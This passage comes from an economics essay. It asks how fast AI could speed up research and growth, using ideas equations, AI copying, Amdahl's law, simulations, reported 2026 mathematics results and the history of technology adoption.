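Hanson reached the same conclusion in 1998 without the equation. He treated faster or smarter thinking as a one-time cut in the cost of certain kinds of production, which would cause a one-time jump in output. He also noted that computers had, in effect, made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up the progress of chips, because the engineers' design problems had also become harder. The ideas equation represents this growing difficulty with β.

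Jones similarly asks whether better human researchers could take the place of more researchers. If each year of education makes a person 5% more productive and everyone studies for twenty years, the workforce is more productive by a constant amount. Technology then follows a higher path, but its growth rate does not stay higher. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

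A level effect can still be large and last a long time. Level effects account for most of the growth in American income per person since 1950, which has averaged about 2% a year. Jones estimates that population growth, the only lasting source of growth in this model, supplied about 0.3 percentage points of that. Nearly all the rest came from changes that must eventually stop, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

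Hanson's is a good argument against the idea that a single improvement in intelligence starts permanent acceleration. It is a much weaker reason to expect a century without rapid change, because a series of such improvements would keep growth fast for as long as they continued.

### Why a few may not stay few

Hanson and More could both treat the number of superintelligences as slow to change. The number of human researchers does change slowly, since each one takes decades to raise and train. But an AI is software, and anyone with the program and enough computers can copy it.

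*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists copying among the advantages of digital minds. A copy has the original's code and memory, so it starts work with everything the original has learned. Operators can start, pause and restart copies as needed. Copies can also share experience afterwards. If they are sufficiently alike, they can even pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to each of them, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words. The report notes a limit to this sharing, since records of another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make such decisions oneself.

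The number of copies depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends: each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. If this continued for a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, so for every AI instance that can run today there could be ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

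In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an even higher rate. They estimate that running a model of fixed ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year and that the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold, so the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

These rates matter for More's claim because they determine how long there would be only "a few" superintelligences. If the world had only enough computing power to run one at first, 25-fold annual growth could bring the number to a million in a little over four years, and tenfold growth in six. Even if spending on computing stopped rising, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, which would allow a million copies in about ten years. The real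 starting number would probably be much higher than one, since the computers that train a large model can afterwards run many copies of it.

This argument's main weakness is that it assumes each copy's ability stays fixed. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs may each require much more computing power, and that a large share of useful work may require the advanced ones. If running the best model took five times as much effective compute every year, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would only double the number of copies. Cyber-defence probably requires the most advanced models, because a defender with last year's model may lose to an attacker with this year's. Companies may also use much of the new computing power for experiments and simulations instead of running more copies. The trends may also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow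 about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity supply, probably within a decade.

However, a company that chooses a better model over more copies expects to get more out of the better model. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think 25-fold probably underestimates how fast AI research effort would grow. For AI, More's two variables draw on the same stock of computing power, so a company can trade one for the other.

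Copying also affects the long-run part of the ideas equation. Jones treats population as special in growth theory because living things multiply in proportion to their number, so one cell becomes two, then four, then eight. Some bacteria could outweigh the Earth in two days if nothing limited them. Copies of an AI can multiply in the same way, using chips and electricity instead of nutrients.

Suppose AIs already do most research and their number grows tenfold a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, and thinking as the only limit, technology would eventually about double every year. If the number of AIs grew 25-fold a year, technology would nearly triple annually. Hanson's one-time jump would become faster growth that lasted as long as the number of AIs kept multiplying. Once computing power grew more slowly, so would technology, much as in the worked example. The result would still be a surge, but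 much higher and possibly much longer than if a million AIs arrived and their number then grew at 3% a year. The equation gives more extreme results if AI progress itself makes the number of AIs grow faster.

### A thousand copies and one mind a thousand times as fast

For convenience, the calculations so far count one AI that thinks at a thousand times human speed as a thousand researchers, but the two are not equivalent.

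A mind that runs a thousand times faster than each of a thousand copies can do nearly anything the copies can do together. In one day it can give a thousand problems a full day's thought each, provided it can keep them separate in memory. The copies can't always match the fast mind, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones and have to happen in sequence. For example, a mathematician who needs the first lemma to guess the second gains little from 999 colleagues working at the same time.

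The duplication parameter, λ, reflects part of this difference. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers produce only about 32 times as much progress. If all researchers instead worked a thousand times as fast, and their experiments ran a thousand times as fast too, progress would be exactly a thousand times as fast whatever the value of λ, because the same events would happen in a thousandth of the time.

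Amdahl's law, from computer science, limits how much extra workers can speed up a single job. If a share s of the job has to happen in sequence, N workers can finish it at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker. Suppose a tenth of the thinking in a job is sequential. One mind that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes the job a thousand times as fast, but a thousand copies at the original speed finish it only 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast.

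*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to teams of AI agents that work with people, where the sequential part is the new thinking that a person has to supply. It also cites Brooks's law, under which adding people to a late project makes the communication burden grow with the square of their number. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs who might need to talk. The paper also mentions a more hopeful rule, Gustafson's law, under which extra workers may not finish one task much sooner but can take on more tasks in the same time. Since there are thousands of diseases, materials and programs to work on, copies may be nearly as good as speed for research as a whole, even if they help much less with any one deep problem.

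It isn't clear how much of research is sequential. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial and can't be solved by parallel work alone. Its examples include physical systems and cellular automata, which are grids of cells whose next states depend on the current states of their neighbours. The only way to find out what certain automata look like after a million steps is to work through the steps.

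Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one long attempt at a question with ten independent attempts that share the same computing budget and count as a success if any of them is right. Splitting the budget helped only once each attempt had enough computing power to make progress, and it helped much more on some tests than on others. Newer models generally gained less from it.

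*Parason* (2026), on the other hand, describes a system that trains models to divide their reasoning into parallel branches. Branching shortened the longest chain of reasoning more on hard questions, by 21,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process) compared with 8,800 on easy ones. But the longest remaining chain was also longer on hard questions, at 29,000 tokens compared with 12,500. By these figures, about two-fifths of the work moved into parallel branches in both cases, so the hard questions still took more than twice as long.

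These tests concern single questions, and a research programme that lasts for years may be easier or harder to divide. Copies of one model also differ from a human team in ways that could raise or lower λ. They can share what they learn much faster than people can, which should reduce duplication. But because they are identical, they may all try the same idea first and overlook the same mistake.

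### What counts as one superintelligence

Max More counted superintelligences the way we count people. This works for augmented humans but not for AI. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. An observer could describe the same system as one model, millions of workers or the property of one company.

Under their standard for superintelligence, even one system could also do the work of a great many researchers. As a rough guide, they ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and does so in at most a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of work. A system that matches them in one year is doing the work of at least 100,000 researchers, or 1% of the world's research effort, on that problem alone.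 If it could work on a hundred such problems at once, it would match all human researchers combined.

A better unit for the pace of research is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that matches the output of one human researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort equals human effort when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. This measure combines the number, speed and quality of AI systems, and it doesn't depend on where one system ends and the next begins. It is harder to observe than the number of chips or running programs, because someone has to estimate how much the research would have achieved without AI. It also doesn't count independent decision-makers, whose number matters more for who holds power than for how fast technology advances.

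Measured in researcher-equivalents, More's claim that a lone superintelligence would change little is true of one running program that does the work of a thousand people. But a system that can run a million such programs in large data centres is also, in a sense, a lone superintelligence, and it belongs in the row with the 101-fold rise.

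## How the size of the advantage affects the pace of change

More's other variable is how far a superintelligence outperforms everyone else. A bigger advantage always helps, but how much depends on the share of the work it applies to.

Suppose a person spends 100 days on a research project, 90 of them thinking and 10 waiting for an experiment. An AI that thinks ten times as fast does the thinking in 9 days and still waits 10, so it finishes in 19 days, or 5.3 times as fast. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast does the thinking in about two hours, but the project still takes just over 10 days. An AI that thinks a million times as fast would finish only about two hours sooner than that.

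This is Amdahl's law again, applied to speed instead of extra workers. If AI speeds up a share s of the work m-fold, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/m)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (s) | Speed-up of the whole job if m is 10 | If m is 1,000 | If m is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
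| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Raising s from 90% to 99% lifts the ceiling from 10 to 100. The last few per cent hardly matter for an AI with a tenfold advantage, but they matter most for one with a thousandfold advantage. Making that AI even faster is almost pointless until someone deals with them.

The formula gives the time for one project, but total output can grow much more, as Gustafson's law suggests. During the ten days of waiting, the thousandfold AI could do the thinking for more than a hundred other projects, if it had laboratories for them all. The economics blogger Noah Smith relies on this in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*, where he expects large numbers of AI researchers to work on many questions in parallel. The gain depends on the kind of delay. A cell culture that needs ten days to grow delays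 each project, but a laboratory can grow thousands at once. If every project needs time on the same particle accelerator, running more projects only makes the queue longer. And when each discovery depends on the one before it, the chain moves at most ten times as fast.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

A real laboratory can also respond to better machines by changing how it spends its money. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the ideas equation) includes this response in his model of what AI could do for research, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He uses the model to quantify what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

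In the model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A parameter θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks by determining which kind of average combines the tasks' outputs into overall progress. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, overall progress also rises without limit when θ = 1, which gives the ordinary average. But it never rises above 2 when θ = −1, which gives the harmonic average used in Amdahl's law.

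In earlier work, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It appeared to be negative in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. But they compared teams made up of different people, so applying the figure to machines is an extrapolation.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of that third went on machines, and the machines became infinitely good at every task they now do, progress would speed up 2.25-fold with θ at −1. In this version of the model, the machine tasks take up a third of the time as well as a third of the money, so doing them instantly makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory then spends the savings on the human tasks, which makes research 1.5 times as fast again. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need telescopes, buildings or chemicals, the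 total gain falls to 1.44-fold.

Much larger gains require machines to take over work that people do now. The next table uses Jones's formula with θ = −1 and his assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Rate of progress if machines become 10 times as productive | 1,000 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
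|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4.1 times | 8.2 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 133 times | 225 times |

If machines take over no new tasks, raising their advantage from tenfold to a thousandfold barely changes the pace. If they take over 90% of the human tasks, the same increase makes progress more than nine times as fast. Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, which it can do in this version of the model only if it takes over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AIs working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even that would fall short of a tenfold acceleration if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside a computer.

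These are initial gains, and part of the acceleration fades later if ideas get harder to find, as it did in the worked example of a million AIs. But even a small gain matters if it lasts. Jones considers growth rising from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, which happens to be a 1.44-fold increase. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

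The model's predictions differ greatly by field. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all of the work is thinking, so a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so Jones expects modest gains there.

He supports this with cases where machines already far outperform people at one task. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, made one step in drug design far more productive but did not speed up the whole process much. In particle physics, computers took over enormous calculations, yet people still do a large share of the important tasks, partly because new tools create new work for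 them.

All of these cases belong in the top row of the table, where a machine becomes extremely good at a narrow set of tasks and people keep doing the rest. They are good evidence against expecting much from a narrow advantage, however large, but we can learn little from them about a superintelligence, which could take over nearly all of a scientist's *mental* work. Its effect would depend on how much of research is mental, which is still an open question.

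### A simulated superintelligence

A cleverer researcher might also choose better experiments. Hendrik Luuk, of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, simulated this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026). In the simulation, an agent has a pool of hypotheses, some useful and some not, and tests them one at a time. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the best hypothesis available instead of picking at random. It is 10% for the ordinary agent and 90% for the superintelligent one. A test takes the same time for both.

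When the remaining tasks were easy, with 70% of the knowledge already in place and no guaranteed duds in the pool, the superintelligence finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent. An agent that picks at random does fairly well in such a pool, so intelligence adds little. With three duds for every real hypothesis, the superintelligence finished 7.5 times as fast, because the ordinary agent went from about 20 steps to nearly 100. The superintelligence's own time hardly changed, going from 12 steps to 13.

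The lead was largest, at 8.9-fold, in a simulated physical science with nine false hypotheses for every true one and tests that took a hundred times as long. Yet even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in a digital field with fast tests. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence can have a huge advantage over people and still make slow progress. His example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

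Luuk also simulated waiting for other people by adding to the digital field ten steps that needed slow authorisation. This reduced the superintelligence's lead from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The ordinary agent lost relatively little because it was already spending so much of its time on bad hypotheses. In 1998, More had likewise argued that the faster a mind works, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting for large, slow organisations.

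Luuk's assumptions determine the size of these gains. In his model, one agent can never beat another by more than the ratio of their probabilities of choosing well, here 90% to 10%, or ninefold. Nobody has measured those probabilities for human scientists. When Luuk set the weaker agent's probability at 0.9% instead of 10%, the lead reached 55-fold. In a field where people find good hypotheses mostly by luck, a superintelligence could therefore outperform them by far more than the headline figures. The simulation gives a good reason to distinguish a large lead from fast progress, but we can't use it to estimate how large the lead would be.

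### How quality can shorten the wait

More remarked that a fast mind must still wait for experiments. This was about superfast minds of human quality, and for those it is almost impossible to refute. A mind of higher quality may need fewer experiments.

If a project needs 20 one-week experiments, run one after another, and a person thinks for four weeks before each, the project takes 100 weeks. A mind of the same quality that thinks a thousand times as fast still has to wait for all 20 experiments, so it finishes in about 20 weeks. A mind that thinks at human speed but needs only 4 experiments also finishes in 20 weeks. A mind with both advantages finishes in just over 4 weeks, about 25 times as fast as the person. If that mind needed only one experiment, it would finish in about a week.

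In the speed-up formula, faster thinking raises m but doesn't reduce the waiting. Better thinking can also reduce the waiting, through more promising hypotheses, experiments that each test several hypotheses, fuller use of old data, or accurate simulations that replace some trials. Luuk's model includes only better choices of hypothesis, so it probably understates what a quality advantage could do for experimental science.

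There is a limit to how much greater intelligence can speed up discovery, because no one can reason their way to a fact that the available evidence leaves open. Luuk argues that Archimedes, however brilliant, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the centuries of mathematics, astronomical records and experiments on the speed of light that came before it. A superintelligence built now would start from a much better position, with access to far more published results than any person could read. How much it could discover without new experiments depends on how much those results already contain, which is very hard to know in advance.

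A quality advantage may also be impossible to match with numbers. In the standard ideas equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does.

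The example relies on judgement, since nobody has run the experiment. It is also less clear over long periods, because students learn, and a large enough class might contain a future Radford. But it is persuasive for a fixed level of ability, and it means that More's point about dividing up the work applies only to a speed advantage. If the AI has ideas that none of those people would have, perhaps no number of them could equal it, in which case its output on that task can't be meaningfully measured in researcher-equivalents.

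Higher-quality intelligence does less to shorten the time spent waiting for other people. A superintelligence could write a better application to a regulator, or plan a project that needs fewer approvals, but it can't shorten a compulsory 60-day review. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. With a better understanding of the disease, a superintelligence might find a sign in the first month that predicts survival, but doctors and regulators would have to trust that sign, and the obvious way to convince them is to follow some patients for five years.

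### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Pure mathematics has about as few physical delays as any field can. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If physical delays are what hold AI back, AI should progress much faster in mathematics than in other fields, and in autumn 2026 it did.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 groups of results from an internal model. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described them the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He highlights a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The release also included methods for multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that beat a barrier dating from the 1960s. In *New Math from OpenAI*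 (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing.

Later that month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. OpenAI also refuted it.

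More results followed in November. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture in number theory. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question that computer scientists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. On the same day, three researchers posted a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which solved another problem that had been open for decades, and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas.

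This is strong evidence of a large advantage, but it is less clear what kind. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and a startup used an internal Claude model to prove it in autumn 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* and the posts before it, writes that people would very likely have proved it themselves with some more years. Other experts had already gone through the proof and written a clear explanation of it, so the advantage here looks like one of speed. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to classify. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem since about 2009, and at first she called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness". She and her colleagues have since understood much of it, but that doesn't show they could have come up with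 it.

Even in mathematics, human understanding soon fell behind the results. When OpenAI released its results, almost no human had understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz spent nearly all her time for the next few weeks studying one of them, with help from other experts and from AI. In early November she gave a three-hour lecture that explained the new construction but did not reach the analysis of why it works. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist who co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous work of checking and explaining (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). He now expected AI to do most of the solving and leave people the rest, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

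Whether human understanding is a bottleneck depends on who uses the results. If people have to understand a theorem before anyone can build on it, progress will slow to the speed at which they learn. Progress will not slow in this way if AI systems can build on one another's proofs, though people may lose track of what is going on.

The effects outside mathematics were small at first. In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. This fits More's expectation that purely intellectual progress could outpace its practical effects. In a late November post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for people who work on hard mathematical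 problems.

Cryptography is one reason to doubt that it will stay there. Much of the encryption that protects payments and private messages relies on some mathematical problems being too hard for computers to solve. A fast enough algorithm for one of these problems could break that encryption without any laboratory or factory. In the same post, Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies had unpublished breakthroughs in this area, though he had not seen the details. Luuk also treats purely digital fields as the main exception to his argument, because trial and error in them can run at computer speed.

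### A growing queue in the laboratory

Scientists who have to test their ideas on physical things report much smaller gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, MIT and elsewhere, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

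Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week makes a scientist only about 1.2 times as productive. The speed-up formula gives about the same result if AI does a fifth of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Hall (2026), reporting on the study for *Scientific American* in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, similarly explained in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet be very good at.

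More's argument would predict a growing backlog, because untested ideas pile up if they become easier to produce but no easier to test. The backlog also suggests that AI in 2026 was better at producing hypotheses than at showing which ones were not worth testing, which is where a quality advantage would help most. However, a longer queue does not mean slower progress. A scientist with fifty untested ideas may make more discoveries than one with five, because the best of fifty is likely to be better than the best of five. The survey also relies on scientists' accounts of their own work, and it came out before the October results, which OpenAI obtained with an internal model that outside scientists could not use. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do in a laboratory than about how research changes when AI helps with part of it.

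The contrast with mathematics may have a cause besides physical delays. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points to how AI companies train their models. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from its mistakes. Few laboratory sciences offer anything similar, because each answer may take weeks of work. AI may therefore have advanced faster in mathematics partly because it is better at mathematics than at laboratory science.

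The two explanations lead to different expectations for subjects such as history and much of philosophy, which need few experiments but have no quick way to check an answer. If the main obstacle is waiting, AI should soon transform these subjects too. If it is the lack of clear answers, they will lag behind along with the laboratory sciences, and faster robots and bigger laboratories will help less than More's argument implies.

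## Widespread human-machine integration and the pace of adoption

In 1998, Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from joining people and machines. He pictured billions of augmented people working in companies whose software linked them together and whose "intelligent agents" dealt with the outside world. This kind of integration doesn't require a brain implant. Someone who directs a group of AI agents from a laptop is an early version of an augmented person, although very few such people far outperform the best unaided experts at nearly all mental work.

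Human-machine integration can raise the number of enhanced minds very quickly, because the people already exist. It increases their advantage less, since part of each mind still works at human speed. If researchers must still do a tenth of their work themselves, the speed-up formula limits them to ten times their old pace, however fast their machines are. Large numbers partly compensate for this. If all 10 million of the world's researchers became twice as productive, the gain would equal the work of ten thousand AIs that each did as much as a thousand people. But with the tenfold limit, those researchers could never do more than ten times their original work, whereas adding a million of those AIs would raise total research effort to 101 times its original level.

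OpenAI's researchers already work somewhat like this. The company estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. Yet staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models. One employee still felt better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

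OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for adoption because its staff build the tools they use. A well-known historical case supports More's expectation that the rest of the economy would be slower.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers were spreading through business while productivity grew slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David (1990) argued that factories had gone through a similar delay with electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of the argument. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the time.

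The delay came largely from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the belts could reach them. When they first bought electric motors, many put a large one where the steam engine had been. This saved some fuel but left the work much as before.

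The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, and owners whose old factories were still sound had good reason to wait until they wore out. Managers and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. Motors supplied more than half of factory power by about 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David estimated that the spread of motors could account for about half of that acceleration.

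### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising can make productivity appear to fall. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute this to investments that national statistics mostly miss, such as new procedures and trained staff.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten employees to redesign the work and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10%, although the ten are making something valuable. Once they return to their normal jobs, the new procedures raise everyone's output by 30%. Total output rises from 90 to 130, so productivity appears to have grown by 44%. The statistics understate progress at first and overstate it later, which gives the curve its J shape. After counting this kind of unmeasured investment in computers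 and software, the three economists calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

A useless technology would also make productivity dip, as firms wasted money on it, so we can't use the J-curve to predict whether disappointing figures will improve. It is a reason to look at what firms are spending on reorganisation, and to lose confidence in an improvement if years of that spending produce nothing.

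More's own example was the business computer, and he had the timing about right. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for the next decade. More was writing three years into that upturn and put it down to companies that had redesigned their processes. That is only part of the explanation, because the industry that made computers and chips was also becoming much more productive. Growth later slowed. A reader of More's newsletter pointed out that American productivity rose by 39% between 1990 and 2005 but by only 21% in the next fifteen years. More agreed that growth had shown no trend towards acceleration, and said there was "no sign" yet of AI changing that.

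### S-shaped adoption

In a comment for the 1998 symposium, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that the share of people who use a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few enthusiasts and rich novelty seekers adopt it first, then the share climbs quickly, and it levels off once most people have the technology. Swedes had nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but by 1998 owning one was no longer a sign of status. Sandberg also thought newer technologies were spreading faster than older ones had.

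The usual equation for such a curve is the logistic one:

share of adopters = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Here t is the date, m is the date by which half have adopted, and g sets the speed of adoption. Adoption takes about 4.4/g years to go from 10% to 90%. If electric motors went from 5% of factory power in 1900 to 50% in 1920, g was about 0.15, so going from 10% to 90% would take about 30 years.

The speed of adoption greatly affects the pace of change, even when the technology is the same. Suppose an AI system doubles the output of every firm that adopts it, all firms start out the same size, and nothing else changes.

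| Years for adoption to go from 10% to 90% | Fastest growth of total output, at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 2 | 38% |

Output ends up twice as high in every row. Growth peaks when about two-fifths of the firms have adopted, then falls towards zero. Adoption alone can therefore produce one of More's surges, with a rise and a levelling off, even if the technology appears overnight. A surge that peaked at 2.5% growth would look like an ordinary boom, but one that peaked at 38% would be unprecedented in economic history.

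Sandberg added that we have to compare how fast technologies are adopted with how fast new ones appear. If each new AI system arrives before most firms have absorbed the last, the leading firms keep extending their lead. Average adoption could then be slow while a small part of the economy changed very fast.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known recent case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI, however important, will spread through the same slow processes as earlier normal technologies such as electricity and the internet, with people in charge throughout.

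Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, product development, and diffusion, each of which has its own pace. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with lawyers. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is a product, and persuading law firms to rely on the tool is diffusion. Rapid invention does not necessarily speed up diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

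More would agree with them about institutions but not about superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. They expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI, which is close to his human-machine integration but without the superhuman minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, keeps their thesis and answers critics who pointed to how fast people had taken up chatbots. It replies that getting instant access to a tool is not the same as integrating it into one's work. It also stresses that a technology's social effects emerge from how people use it, and that nobody can predict them from the technology alone. The spread of AI companions, for instance, surprised most observers. But if these effects are so hard to predict, that is also a reason to be less sure that change will be slow.

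Radiology seems to support them. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to an article in Prospect. But most of these models do one narrow job, such as spotting a particular abnormality. As with AlphaFold, we can learn little from them about an AI that could do everything a radiologist does at a screen.

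### Whether AI has to wait for reorganisation

Critics of the comparison with electricity argue that AI doesn't need new wires or buildings because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own. An improved model can also replace the old one for every user on the same day.

Access has spread fast in some places. The blogger Philipp Dubach collects three industry surveys in which 90 to 93% of software developers used AI tools. But Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that only 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. American labour productivity grew by 2% to 3% in both 2024 and 2025, faster than in most of the 2010s but no faster than in the late 1990s. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI.

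Another reply is that an AI worker needs less reorganisation than a new machine. An AI that can do a whole job could read the firm's manuals, take instructions in ordinary language and start in an existing post, as a new employee does. It could also do much of the planning for a larger reorganisation, which an electric motor couldn't. This reply is strong if AI can do whole jobs. If it can do only parts of them, someone has to divide up the work and fit the pieces back together, which is the kind of redesign that took factories so long.

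Competition could also push out humans who slow work down. A new company built around AI has no old procedures to replace, and if it can deliver in a day what its rivals deliver in a month, they have to copy it or lose their customers. Human approval would then disappear where customers don't value it and the law doesn't require it. It would last longer in medicine, auditing and aviation, where a qualified person has to sign off and may be liable. Competition also gives firms a reason to drop human checks too early, so a fast transition would not necessarily be well managed.

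The weight these replies deserve depends partly on how much AI already helps people with their work. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists this among the points on which it most invites objections. The best evidence comes from programming.

### The METR developer trials

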